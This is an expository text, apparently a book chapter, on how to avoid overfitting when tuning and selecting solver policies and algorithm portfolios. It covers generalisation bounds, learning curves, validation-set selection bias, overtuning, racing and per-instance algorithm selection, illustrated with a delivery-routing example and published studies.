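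Part of the looseness comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the costs, so the bound must hold even for a policy that is perfect on half the days and 20% too long on the other half. A more typical policy might have a standard deviation of 2 points from day to day. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance, and if no candidate has a standard deviation above 2 points, the bound for 600 days and 1,000 candidates falls from 1.9 points to about 0.5. About 100 days would be enough for a bound of 1.9 points.

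The union bound is also loose because it adds up the candidates' chances of bad luck as though these never overlapped. Two similar settings make nearly the same decisions, so they tend to do well or badly on the same days, and a thousand settings may behave like a few dozen independent ones. Choosing the best candidate also requires only that the candidates are ranked correctly, not that their costs are estimated accurately. If roadworks lengthen every candidate's routes in March, all the training costs rise together and the best candidate remains the best.

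The main reason is probably that the theorems must hold for every distribution, including the worst one. If the candidates ranked in the same order on every instance, a single instance would be enough to find the best, but a bound that depends only on $M$ and $N$ cannot reflect this. The advice about homogeneous sets makes sense for the same reason, because the more consistently the same settings do well across instances, the fewer instances are needed.

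The formulas are still useful for comparing options. In the company's case, doubling the 600 days would cut the bound from 1.9 points to 1.3, while shortening the list from 1,000 candidates to 30 would cut it to 1.5 without more data. The formulas also show why it helps to let a learned component make fewer decisions, and why per-instance algorithm selection needs more data as the portfolio grows. They cannot correct for a sample that breaks their assumptions. If neighbouring days resemble each other, 600 days contain less information than 600 independent draws, and no bound of this kind covers a change in the city after day 600.

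More instances help only if the tuning program has time to use them. Eggensperger and colleagues recommend a tuning budget at least as long as the default setting would take to run on 200 to 1,000 instances, and longer for mixed instance sets or solvers with many parameters.

### Drawing a learning curve

The company can find out how much its own policy gains from more data by training on subsets of different sizes. A *learning curve* plots the cost against the number of training instances. The engineers pick random subsets of 75, 150 and 300 of the 600 training days, run the complete training procedure on each subset and on the full set, and measure every resulting policy on the same 200 validation days. Suppose the results are these, as average excess length:

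| Training days | Cost on those days | Cost on validation days |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 150 | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| 300 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| 600 | 2.3% | 4.0% |

The training cost rises with more data because it gets harder to fit every day's peculiarities, and the validation cost falls because the policy learns fewer of them. In theory, the gap for a fixed class of policies shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt N$, which suggests a curve for extrapolating. The validation costs fit $3.0 + 24/\sqrt{N}$ well. This curve predicts 3.7% for 1,200 days and 3.5% for 2,400, and it never falls below 3.0%. Extrapolating to twice the largest size is reasonable, but extrapolating to a hundred times that size is a guess. The company would have to wait at least another 20 months to gain 0.3 percentage points, so it might do better to generate artificial days or try a different type of policy.

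If the curve goes flat while the two costs are still far apart, this suggests that the validation days differ from the training days, because more data from the old period is not closing the gap. If the two costs meet at a high level, the policy is too simple, and extra days won't help. The branching experiments in the previous section give curves with two points. On set covering, the curve for the sparse models of Bayramoğlu and colleagues was already flat at 30 instances, while the plain neural network that Liu and colleagues trained was still improving beyond 100.

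Results from small subsets vary a lot, so the engineers should train on several and average the costs. They can draw eight separate subsets of 75 days from their 600, but only two of 300, and the last point on the curve, at 600 days, comes from a single training set. Retraining with a new random seed shows how much the outcome depends on the seed, but not how much it depends on which 600 days the company happened to record. The engineers should also give each run the same tuning as the final policy, such as the choice of network size, because a network that suits 600 days may be much too large for 75 and would make the curve look steeper than it is.

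The engineers can train on random subsets of the 600 days to estimate how much additional days from the same period would help. To decide whether to keep older records, they should train on the latest 150, 300 and 600 days before the validation period. If the policy trained on the latest 300 days does better than the one trained on all 600, the older days are out of date and the company should train on a shorter history.

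## Choosing among candidates with the validation set

The delivery company's engineers now have many candidate policies, all developed using days 1 to 600. Some are copies of the same network saved at different points in its training, some are networks that differ in size or learning rate, and a few are programs that a language model wrote. The engineers choose one by running each on days 601 to 800, the validation set.

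### Counting and scoring the candidates

Engineers can easily count too few candidates. If they train one network for 100 passes over the data and compare the copies saved after each pass, or *checkpoints*, they have 100 candidates. Training every combination of four network sizes, five learning rates and five random seeds also gives 100. Each setting that a tuning program returns counts, as does each generated program. A policy that somebody tried on the validation days in March and dropped also counts, because it was dropped for its score on those days.

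How the engineers should treat training seeds depends on whether the company will retrain the network. If it will install one trained network and keep it, the network from each seed is a separate candidate. If it will retrain every month, next month's network will come from a new seed, so the engineers should average each training recipe's validation score over seeds and choose the recipe with the best average.

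The comparison then goes as follows.

1. Write down the candidates and the rule for choosing among them before looking at any validation score.
2. Run every candidate on every validation instance, with the same time limit, the same type of machine and, for a randomised solver, the same few seeds.
3. Give a crash or an invalid route a fixed bad score and keep it in the average, since dropping it would reward a candidate for failing on hard days.
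4. Average each candidate's cost, and compute the day-by-day differences between the leader and its closest rivals.
5. If the leader is ahead by clearly more than chance would explain, take it. If several candidates are about level, take the simplest or the fastest to run.

If there is time for only 200 runs per candidate, one run on each of the 200 days is better than a random mix of days and seeds. *On Performance Estimation in Automatic Algorithm Configuration* points out that the random mix adds randomness of its own.

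After choosing, the engineers may want to retrain with the winning recipe on days 1 to 800, so that the policy learns from the most recent days. This produces a new policy, so they have to retrain before the final test and run that test on the new policy.

Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) followed much the same steps in *Revisiting Learning to Delegate*. A language model proposed 157 programs for a routing solver that improves a solution piece by piece. Each program decides which routes the solver reoptimises together next. Wang and colleagues scored the working programs on 90 instances by the percentage they cut from the cost of the starting routes. They then ran the best 12 on 90 other instances, each with the same three solver seeds. The top three cut the cost by 5.24%, 5.20% and 5.18%.

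They chose the leader as their main program and tested it in seven settings, which combined two families of instances, three sizes and two repair solvers. The programs in second and third place both did better than the leader in all seven. The likely reason is that 90 instances were too few to separate the three reliably. On 270 similar test instances, the margin of error for the leader's difference from older methods was about 0.05 points (a strict margin, adjusted for 21 comparisons). On 90 instances it would be about 0.09, more than twice the 0.04 gap between first and second place. Switching to the runner-up after these tests would have made the test instances a second validation set.

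Validation on a single instance can do little more than find broken programs. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) has language models write up to 40 heuristics for each planning domain and keeps the one that examines the fewest states on one problem. This removes programs that crash, but in two of the domains several of the remaining heuristics tied.

Validation instances also lose their value if the search keeps learning from them. *Accelerating Dynamic Route Re-solving via Robust Solver Evolution in Automatic Heuristic Design* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) evolves heuristics for the travelling salesman problem on half of 50 generated instances and uses the other half to decide which programs survive each round. This probably removes programs that suit only the training half. But the survivors are the parents of the next round, so after a few rounds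 the population has adapted to both halves and the second is effectively training data too. Ma and colleagues report that their programs recompute a tour 2.2 to 4.4 times faster on average after stops move, appear or disappear. Those tests included altered versions of all 50 source instances, and the method also penalised long and uneven solving times, so the speedups are weak evidence for the value of the validation step alone.

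### Real cost against proxies

A learned branching rule can be scored with much less computation than running the solver takes, by collecting search states from unseen instances and counting how often the rule picks the same variable as strong branching. A network that copies good delivery routes can be scored similarly, by the share of stops at which it makes the same next choice as the stored route. A policy could match 95% of those choices and still send a van on unnecessary trips across a river.

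*Lookback for Learning to Branch* (2022) compares two ways of choosing among trained networks, one of which takes much more computation than the other. It trains graph neural networks on small instances of the four MILP families from the earlier branching experiments, with a grid of training settings and five seeds for each. The faster method selects the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out states. The slower method uses each network to solve 100 new medium-sized instances. Of the networks that solve the most instances, it keeps those within a small tolerance of the fastest (one second, for example) to allow for noise in the running times, and then selects the one with the smallest search trees.

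The two ways of choosing a network agreed only for set covering. Networks chosen by accuracy did poorly on both time and tree size, and for independent set they did so poorly that the paper's plot omits them to keep its scale readable. Cutting the time limit from 30 minutes to 15 also changed the choice in two problem families, so validation should use the limit that will apply in practice.

Accuracy is misleading for two likely reasons. A bad choice near the top of the tree leads the solver to subproblems unlike those in the training data, where the rule does even worse. An accurate rule can also lose time elsewhere, for example on subproblems that are slow to solve. Bayramoğlu and colleagues note that the best-known graph network for branching beat the default solver only with a graphics processor. On ordinary processors the default was faster, even though the network made the same choices.

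Even when engineers measure actual solving effort, they have to decide how to average it. *Learning in Spatial Branching* (2024) studies nonlinear problems, where a rule imitating strong branching tended to have the smallest trees by the geometric mean and the largest by the ordinary mean. Such a rule does well on most instances and very badly on a few. The ordinary mean is the better measure for a user who pays for total computing time, because those few instances account for most of it.

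Proxies are still useful for shortening the list. The engineers can discard networks with very low accuracy without running them. Counting search steps instead of seconds is also reasonable, provided that the count correlates well with running time, as *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* warns.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose the engineers have 100 candidates which, unknown to them, are all equally good, with an expected excess length of 4.0%. Each candidate's excess varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4 points, which makes them more erratic than the typical policy of the previous section. The average over 200 validation days then has a standard error of

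$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.28 \text{ points}.$$

Chance will make some candidates score too low and others too high. The lowest of 100 independent, normally distributed averages lies about 2.51 standard errors below their common mean, so the winner's score will be about $2.51 \times 0.28 \approx 0.7$ points too low. The engineers will install a policy that had an excess of about 3.3% on the validation set, but its average excess in use will be 4.0%.

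In practice the candidates' costs are not independent, because a hard day raises all of them. If the costs of any two candidates on the same day have a correlation of 0.9, then 90% of the variance comes from the day and shifts every candidate's cost by the same amount, which does not affect their ranking. The remaining 10% is specific to each candidate and has a standard deviation of $4\sqrt{0.1} \approx 1.26$ points. Averaged over 200 days, this gives a standard error of 0.09 points, so the winner's validation cost is only about 0.2 points too low.

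| Candidates | Bias if independent | Bias at correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |
| 100 | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |

This is why every candidate is scored on the same days. If each one ran on its own random 200 days, some would score better because they drew easier days, and the bias would return to 0.7. The correlation does not make the score itself precise, because the 200 days may have been a little easy overall, which would make every candidate look better by the same amount.

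The calculation assumes that:

- the candidates have the same expected cost and the same spread, and every pair has the same correlation;
- the days are independent;
- the averages are roughly normal;
- nobody changed a candidate after seeing its validation score.

The bias is larger when neighbouring days resemble each other. Running times of exact solvers are often so skewed that a few instances determine the average, which makes the normal approximation poor.

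The assumption of equal quality matters most. Among equally good candidates, choosing the lucky one costs nothing, and the only harm is a wrong forecast. If the candidates really differ, the lead is partly real. Suppose their expected costs are themselves normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and let $e$ be the standard error of the part of the score that candidates don't share. On average, the fraction of the winner's lead over the typical candidate that is real is

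$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

With $s = 0.5$ points, this is 76% for independent scores ($e = 0.28$) and 97% at correlation 0.9 ($e = 0.09$). The chosen policy is on average 0.16 points worse than the best of the 100 in the first case and 0.02 points worse in the second. Validation is therefore a good way to choose a policy, but the chosen policy's validation score is a poor forecast of its performance.

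### Overtuning

A validation set can also make the choice itself worse as a search goes on. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens when people tune machine-learning models. Let $a_1, \dots, a_t$ be the successive leaders of a search, each with the best validation score up to that point. Schneider and colleagues define *overtuning* as

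$$C(a_t) - \min_{s \le t} C(a_s),$$

the expected cost of the current leader minus that of the best leader so far. Settings that the program tried but that never led do not enter. Dividing by the largest gain over the first setting, $C(a_1) - \min_s C(a_s)$, gives *relative overtuning*.

Suppose the company's search has three successive leaders with validation costs of 5.0%, 4.4% and 4.2%, and expected costs of 5.2%, 4.4% and 4.8%. The last step lowered validation cost by 0.2 points but raised expected cost by 0.4 points. The search had previously reduced expected cost by 0.8 points, so it lost half of that gain, and the relative overtuning is 0.5. A value above 1 means that the final choice is worse than the first setting tried. As with overfitting, a gap between validation cost and expected cost does not by itself show overtuning.

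Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, 70% had lost less than a tenth of their gain, and about 10% ended up worse than where they started. These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs in which no leader improved the test score by at least 0.001 over the first setting, because dividing by so small a gain is not meaningful. The 10% is therefore not a share of all runs, and some of the excluded runs may also have ended worse than they started. Schneider and colleagues also had to estimate the expected costs from finite test sets, and random error in these estimates can look like overtuning. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the runs overtuned.

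The mechanism also applies to solvers, since it needs only noisy scores and a search that keeps the best-scoring candidate. The percentages probably don't carry over, because the collections contain classifiers and regression models but no routing policies or branching rules. Solver settings can differ in speed by factors of 2 or 20, which makes the good ones easier to recognise, but a single time-out under PAR10 can dominate the average, which makes the scores noisier. Solver researchers can often generate more instances, while a hospital with 500 patient records can't. But many solver researchers select on the training instances, which carries a larger risk than anything Schneider and colleagues measured.

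### Remedies

The simplest remedy is more validation data. In one of the collections, researchers systematically varied the conditions over 14,400 runs of 500 settings each. Going from 500 data points to 5,000 cut the odds of overtuning by about 47%. For the company, four times as many validation days would halve the 0.7-point bias.

*Cross-validation* uses different parts of the same data in turn as the validation set. Repeating a fivefold version five times cut the odds by about 38% compared with a single split. The company's records are in date order, so the validation days should always come after the training days. The engineers could train each recipe on days 1 to 400 and validate on days 401 to 500, then train on days 1 to 500 and validate on days 501 to 600, and so on up to day 800. That gives 400 validation days instead of 200 and reduces the standard error from 0.28 to 0.20 points,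 but it takes four training runs per recipe. The score measures the recipe rather than a single network, because it comes from four different networks, so the engineers would retrain the winner afterwards. For programs written by a language model, they would have to repeat the entire search in each turn, since a finished program has already adapted to the days it was developed on.

Another idea is to *reshuffle*, or draw a new training and validation split for each setting, so that no setting is chosen because it suits one particular split. Over all the conditions that Schneider and colleagues examined, reshuffling slightly raised the odds of overtuning, but with a single split and one particular measure of classification quality, it cut them by about 23% and led to better final choices. Reshuffling also gives up the comparison on identical instances, which matters a lot in the company's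 example. The engineers could use changing samples of days during a long search and then compare the last few candidates on one common set.

Longer searches overtune more, although in the fitted model the odds of overtuning level off after about 380 of the 500 settings. When Schneider and colleagues tested a rule for stopping the search early, it reduced the amount of overtuning only a little, but they tested it together with fivefold cross-validation, where there was not much to reduce. Stopping early can also miss a better setting. Search programs that use a statistical model of past results, including a newer version of SMAC, overtuned slightly more often than random search but lost roughly a quarter less when they did.

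Finally, one can split the validation data, search with one part, and use the other, a *second selection set*, to choose among the finalists. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque that tuned classifiers on 118 datasets, in which this made the final models worse because the search had less data. The company would face the same problem, since splitting its 200 validation days in half would raise the standard error during the search from 0.28 to 0.40 points. The problem largely disappears with a generator, and Wang and colleagues could test their 12 finalists on 90 new instances without taking any from the search.

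### The best of several tuning runs

Tuning programs such as ParamILS and SMAC make random choices, so two runs on the same instances end with different settings. The usual protocol, which *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* recommends, is to run the program 10 to 25 times, evaluate each final setting on the whole training set, since a single run may not have done so, and keep the best.

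Each run's settings were fitted to the training instances, so their scores on those instances are already biased, as Hutter and colleagues acknowledge. Choosing the best of 25 runs by those scores adds a second round of selection to the one within each run. This does little harm if the instances are numerous and similar, like the N-Rooks formulas.

Styles, Hoos and Müller (2012), in *Automatically Configuring Algorithms for Scaling Performance*, found a case where it did a lot of harm. They wanted to speed up LKH, a leading heuristic solver for the travelling salesman problem, on instances of up to 6,000 cities, which can take the default configuration hours to solve. A single tuning run on those instances could have taken a year, so they tuned on smaller ones that the default solves in under a minute. They ran ParamILS 300 times for 24 hours each, then drew runs at random from this pool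 to estimate the results a user would get with 10, 25 or 50 runs.

They compared the usual protocol with two others that use a set of intermediate instances, on which default LKH needs 350 to 580 seconds. The table gives the median speedup over the default on the hard test instances, so a value below 1 means tuning made LKH slower. Bracketed figures are the speedups on the instances used for selection.

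| Tuned on | Selected on | 10 runs | 25 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Same easy | 0.82 (2.78) | 0.73 (3.47) | 0.67 (4.09) |
| Easy | Intermediate | 1.29 (1.29) | 1.52 (1.59) | 1.71 (1.84) |
| Intermediate | Same intermediate | 0.92 (1.25) | 0.97 (2.06) | 0.97 (2.08) |

In the top row, every additional tuning run improved the selection score but worsened the result, because more runs gave more chances to find a setting that was very good on easy instances and bad on hard ones. The best setting in the pool was 3.19 times as fast as the default on the test instances, but it could not be identified from the easy instances.

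The easy instances were both reused and too easy, so the top row can't separate the effects of the two faults. The middle and bottom rows both select on the intermediate instances, but in the bottom row the tuning program had already used them. There, with 25 runs, the selected setting looked 2.06 times as fast as the default but was in fact slightly slower. In the middle row, where the settings had not been tuned on these instances, the score of 1.59 was close to the 1.52 on the test instances. Reuse alone therefore seems to make selection less reliable, although tuning on intermediate instances also allows fewer trials in 24 hours and may have found worse settings.

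### Harder instances, and racing

The middle row is the protocol that Styles and colleagues call "train easy, select intermediate". Easy instances run quickly enough for thousands of trials, and testing the results on harder instances then shows which still perform well. On CPLEX, where the usual protocol already worked, the new one did better, with a median speedup of 2.24 against 1.63 for 25 runs.

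Styles and colleagues chose the intermediate instances by measuring the default solver's running time on the hard test set, then taking new instances whose difficulty lay between the 12.5th and 20th percentiles of that distribution. Measuring those percentiles on a separate sample of hard instances would be cleaner, because the test set would then have no influence before the end, though knowing the default's running times does little to favour any particular setting.

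Validation takes much longer on harder instances. The default configuration took 19 minutes to run on all the easy LKH instances and 20 hours on the intermediate ones, and each finalist must be run separately. In *Ordered Racing Protocols for Automatically Configuring Algorithms for Scaling Performance*, Styles and Hoos (2013) reduce this time by *racing*, which drops weak candidates before they have run on every instance.

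1. Run all remaining candidates on the next instance.
2. Find the leader, the candidate with the lowest PAR10 so far.
3. For each rival, check whether the leader's advantage could be luck. Take the two candidates' running times on all instances so far, swap the pair on each instance with probability one half, and recompute the ratio of their averages. Repeat this 100,000 times.
4. If swapping rarely gives the leader an advantage as large as the real one, drop the rival.
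5. Continue until one candidate, no instances or no time remains.

The threshold for "rarely" is 10% divided by the number of rivals, to allow for the many comparisons. With 25 candidates it is about 0.42%. Even a leader that wins on every instance needs eight instances to get below that, since $1/2^7$ is 0.78% and $1/2^8$ is 0.39%. All 25 candidates therefore have to run on the first eight instances. For this reason, Styles and Hoos present the instances in order of increasing difficulty for the default and leave the slow ones until few candidates remain.

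For LKH with 50 days of processor time, the median speedups were 1.52 for plain selection on intermediate instances, 1.85 for racing, and 2.11 for a hypothetical perfect selector that always picks the setting with the best test result. Racing's median speedup fell to 1.71 when it used random instead of increasing order. With 100 days, racing and the perfect selector both had a median speedup of 2.29.

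Selection can only choose among the candidates the search has found. For the satisfiability solver Lingeling, even the perfect selector gained at most 8%, probably because its developer had already tuned it by hand on these instances. In one CPLEX experiment with SMAC and a small budget, the median choice of every method, including the perfect selector, was slower than the default, so the default should always be among the candidates.

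Racing lets the same computing time cover more instances, but it does not remove selection bias, because the surviving policy is still scored on the instances used to select it. The company does not need racing, because its policies take seconds per day and it can easily run all 100 on all 200 days.

### Validation sets that grow

A fixed set of harder instances can't be used to rank candidates if they all solve every instance or if none of them solve any. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, avoid this by generating validation instances during training until the policy starts to fail.

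Their subject is planning, the search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as loading, driving and unloading trucks until every package is in place. The policy is a graph neural network trained on optimal plans for small instances and intended for much larger ones. Its performance is measured by *coverage*, the share of instances it solves. After each pass over the training data, *dynamic validation* scores the network as follows.

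1. Start one object above the largest training size, where objects are things like trucks, packages and places.
2. Generate ten instances of that size and run the policy on them, with a limit on the number of actions.
3. If it solves at least 30%, go up by one object and repeat. Otherwise stop.
4. Add up the coverages for all the sizes. This sum is the score.

Gros and colleagues compared this with selection on a fixed set of larger instances, either by imitation loss (how far the network's predictions are from the optimal planner's) or by coverage. All three methods chose from the checkpoints of the same training run, so any difference in their results comes from the selection method. The table gives the largest size at which the chosen policy still solved at least 30% of new test instances, for four of the nine planning domains.

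| Domain | Fixed set, imitation loss | Fixed set, coverage | Dynamic validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 56 | 24 | 59 |
| Gripper | 40 | 27 | 74 |
| Transport | 23 | 37 | 67 |
| Logistics | 13 | 15 | 29 |

Dynamic validation chose the best policy in all nine domains, by this measure and by total coverage over all sizes. The gain was small in Blocksworld and large in most of the others.

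The two fixed-set columns complicate the advice about proxies, because imitation loss beat real coverage in four of the nine domains. The fixed sets were probably too small. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies for Classical Planning* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes fixed sets of only 12 instances. Coverage on 12 instances can take just 13 values, so many of the 100 checkpoints must tie, while the loss can still separate them. The real objective is the right thing to measure, but the validation set needs enough instances to distinguish the checkpoints.

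The earlier paper also explains why the validation sizes must be strictly larger than the training sizes. If they overlap, the policy with the best validation score may have learned to generalise only up to the largest size the two sets share.

Dynamic validation, as Gros and colleagues describe it, draws new instances at each check, so no checkpoint can adapt to a fixed set. It took about eight times as long as validation by coverage on a fixed set, though this extra time is needed only during training. Because each checkpoint is evaluated on different instances, some of the chance variation between instances no longer cancels out when checkpoints are compared. Starting the generator from the same seed at each check would make the instances identical again, but checkpoints could then adapt to them.

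The delivery company has no generator for its real days, but if it expects 50% more stops next year, it can still build larger validation days by adding some of one validation day's customers to another's. It can then compare the candidates on these as well as on the 200 original validation days. It would need new reference routes for the larger days, and all the customers would have to come from days 601 to 800 so that the 200 test days stay unused.

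## Choosing an algorithm for each instance

The delivery company has so far looked for one policy to run every day. If one policy does best on days with mostly downtown customers and another on days with many suburban ones, the company can keep both and choose between them each morning. This is called algorithm selection, and it takes four steps.

1. Build a portfolio of policies that do well on different days.
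2. Compute the features of the new instance, such as the number of stops and the share of them in the suburbs.
3. Predict each policy's cost from these features, with a model fitted to past days on which every policy ran.
4. Run the policy with the lowest predicted cost.

Some selectors predict which algorithm in each pair will do better on the new instance, then run the one with the most wins. Others group similar past instances and run the algorithm that did best on the group closest to the new instance. Neither approach needs a separate performance prediction for each algorithm.

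Selection has worked especially well for logical formulas, where one solver may finish in seconds and another may run out of time on the same formula. A selector called SATzilla won several first places in the 2009 SAT Competition and the 2012 SAT Challenge (Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff, 2018, *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*). The SAT Competition then banned portfolios for some years, to turn attention back to individual solvers. Computing the features of an industrial formula can take more than half of the time budget. Many selectors therefore first run one solver briefly, to solve easy instances without computing features.

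### The single best solver and the oracle

Two yardsticks show how much a selector achieves. The *single best solver* is the member of the portfolio with the lowest average cost on the training instances, and it is what a user without a selector would run. The *oracle*, or virtual best solver, always picks the method that turns out best on the instance and spends no time on the choice. With $m$ for average cost, Lindauer and colleagues measure the *remaining gap*:

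$$\frac{m_{\text{selector}} - m_{\text{oracle}}}{m_{\text{single best}} - m_{\text{oracle}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the selector matches the oracle, 1 means it does no better than the single best solver, and anything above 1 means it does worse than that solver. One minus this value is the share of the gap between the single best solver and the oracle that the selector closes.

Suppose the company has three policies and a selector that runs A when fewer than 30% of the stops are in the suburbs and B otherwise. The table gives the excess length, in percent, on six days that were not used to build the policies or the selector.

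| Day | Suburban stops | A | B | C | Oracle | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 (A) |
| 2 | 15% | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 (A) |
| 3 | 20% | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 (A) |
| 4 | 45% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 (B) |
| 5 | 60% | 8 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 (B) |
| 6 | 70% | 9 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 (B) |
| Average | | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

If C also had the lowest average on the training days, it is the single best solver, even though it is the best policy on only one of these six days. The selector leaves $(17-15)/(24-15)$, or 22%, of the gap and closes the other 78%.

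The selector made one mistake, on day 4, which added 2 points. If it had instead made its one mistake on day 6, by running A, it would still have chosen correctly five times out of six, but the mistake would have added 7 points and the selector would have closed only 22% of the difference. The number of correct choices is therefore a poor measure of a selector. Under PAR10, the effects of two mistakes can differ far more.

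When the goal is a short route, the company can match the oracle by running all three policies and keeping the shortest route. If each policy takes a few seconds, the company should do that instead of using a selector. Selection is useful when there isn't time to run every policy, or when the goal is to minimise running time itself.

With randomised solvers, the oracle's average time can be lower than any selector could achieve. Suppose three solvers each take either 100 or 300 seconds on every instance, with equal probability. Any selector would average 200 seconds, because the solvers do not differ in any way that features could reveal. But if the researchers ran each solver once per instance, the oracle would pick the shortest of three random times, which averages 125 seconds. No selector could close this gap of 75 seconds, because a selector has to commit to one solver in advance. Running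 all three solvers in parallel on three processors would achieve the 125-second average.

Lindauer and colleagues think this is the main reason selectors did poorly on SAT12-RAND, a collection of random formulas with 31 solvers. Most of the best solvers are highly randomised, and the data came from one run per solver. The oracle was 12 times as fast as the single best solver, yet most selectors in their 2015 competition did no better than the single best solver. Averaging several runs with different seeds would give a more realistic oracle.

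### Four choices that can overfit

The portfolio, the features, the predictor and the baseline all come from data, and each can be overfitted to it.

If the portfolio included the lookup table of old routes, a selector fitted to costs from the training days would learn to run the table every morning, because it is perfect on those days. Real policies overfit less, but their costs on their own training days still understate their costs on new days, and a selector fitted to those costs will favour the policies that overfit most. The selector therefore has to be fitted to costs from days that the policies did not learn from.

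*LLM-Guided Graph Generation for Structure-Based Local Improvement Methods* (Xia, Peruvemba Ramaswamy and Szeider, 2026) shows how choosing the portfolio and features on the test instances can inflate a result. The method improves a solution by repeatedly re-solving part of the problem, and it has 30 configurations. Xia and colleagues trained a selector on 70% of the instances from 20 types of problem and tested it on the rest, with every type in both parts. The selector beat an hour-long run of Gurobi on 39.6% of the test instances (weighted so that each type counts equally), against 19.3% for the best single configuration. They then removed configurations and features one by one whenever this improved the result on the *test* instances, and the share rose to 44.0%. They describe this as a post-hoc analysis of what pruning might gain, so 39.6% is the figure to compare with other methods.

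Selecting features by their score on held-out instances can still lead to the wrong choice if those instances resemble the training instances too closely. Tanaka and colleagues, whose model relied on features that the optimisers ignore, also tried features computed only from the order of the function values. For a portfolio of two optimisers that use only that order, the model with these features had an R² of 0.66 both before and after they stretched the functions, while the model with the usual features lost most of its accuracy. But the order-based features scored worst of the three sets compared on the original test instances, so selecting by that score would have discarded the features that best kept their accuracy after the stretching.

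The choice of predictor depends just as much on the data. *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) compares five selection methods. The best one depends mainly on which algorithms are in the portfolio, and less on how many there are. It also depends on whether the test leaves out instances or whole problem classes, so the validation split should match the intended use here too.

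The choice of baseline can make selectors look worse or better than they are. Lindauer and colleagues choose the single best solver on the training instances, as a user would have to. *ASlib* (2015), the standard library of selection benchmarks, defines it as the best solver over all the instances of a collection, including the test instances. Because that choice uses test results, it makes selectors look slightly worse. Comparing them with a solver's default setting when a better single setting was available makes them look better.

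The remedy is to repeat all four choices inside the training part of every split. For the company, one split could work like this:

1. Train a dozen policies on days 1 to 400.
2. Run all of them on days 401 to 600. Use only these costs to pick the portfolio, choose the features, fit and tune the predictor, and identify the single best policy.
3. Run the selector and the single best policy on days 601 to 800, and compare their average excess.

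If the company also tries other split dates, it has to redo steps 1 and 2 for each. The portfolios will probably differ between splits, which is fine because the score then estimates how well the whole procedure works. But if the portfolio changes completely each time, that suggests 200 days are too few to choose one.

### How large should the portfolio be?

A larger portfolio gives the selector more to choose from and more ways to choose badly. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2020), in *Generalization in portfolio-based algorithm selection*, gave the first guarantees that cover the choice of the portfolio and the selector together. They consider an algorithm with one numerical parameter, a portfolio of settings for it, and a selector that maps each instance to one of those settings. As in the earlier theory, the cost on a fixed instance is a step function of the parameter. If costs lie between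 0 and 1, then with high probability the gap between training cost and expected cost is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \kappa \log t}{N}},$$

ignoring further logarithmic factors. The bound holds for every portfolio and every selector in the class at once, so it doesn't matter how the engineers found theirs. The symbols are:

- $N$, the number of training instances.
- $\kappa$, the number of settings in the portfolio.
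- $t$, the largest number of steps in the cost of any one instance as the parameter varies.
- $d$, the *Natarajan dimension* of the class of selectors, which measures how freely they can sort instances into groups, one group per setting.

More precisely, $d$ is the size of the largest set of instances for which we can name two different groups per instance such that, whichever of the two we pick for each instance, some selector in the class sorts every instance into the group we picked. If every selector sorts the instances in the same way, $d$ is 0.

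The proof extends the interval-counting argument for a single parameter. The steps of $N$ instances divide the parameter's range into at most $Nt$ intervals, and no cost changes within an interval. Choosing a portfolio therefore amounts to choosing $\kappa$ intervals, so there are at most $(Nt)^\kappa$ different portfolios. Once the intervals are fixed, the only remaining choice is how to assign instances to them, and $d$ limits the number of possible assignments. Taking logarithms turns the product of these two counts into a sum, which gives the two terms in the bound.

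For common selectors, $d$ also grows with the size of the portfolio. If a selector predicts each setting's performance as a weighted sum of $m$ features, $d$ is of order $m\kappa$. With 140 features and ten settings this is 1,400, while $\kappa \log_2 t$ is about 106 for $t = 1{,}600$. The comparison is rough because the constants are unspecified, but it suggests that training a selector with many features takes far more data than choosing the ten settings. For regression trees, which split the instances by yes-or-no tests on features, $d$ is of order $\kappa$ times the number of leaves, again up to logarithmic factors.

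Balcan and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{(d+\kappa)/N}$, so a large portfolio can overfit even with a very simple selector. In their construction, an instance is a number $z$ between 0 and 1, and the setting $\rho$ succeeds on it if $z \le \rho$. With ten settings, the range splits into ten equal parts. Every selector sends the instances in part $i$ to setting $i$, so the assignment never changes and $d = 0$. Each setting can lie either at the upper end of its part or halfway along it. An instance at the upper end of a part succeeds in the first case and fails in the second, so with one such instance in each part, the ten settings can produce any pattern of successes and failures.

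The company would have the same problem if it divided its 600 days into ten fixed types and tuned a separate setting for each. It would not need to learn which setting to run, but each setting would be tuned on only 60 days and could overfit them.

A further theorem compares the learned selector with an oracle that has the best possible portfolio and always picks the best member for each instance. Apart from the generalisation gap, the selector can do worse because its portfolio is not the best one, or because it does not always pick the best member. The loss from picking the wrong member can be measured on the training instances. To limit the loss from the portfolio itself, a greedy method can build it by repeatedly adding the setting that helps most. When performance is a quantity to maximise, this method guarantees at least 63% of the best achievable performance on the training set.

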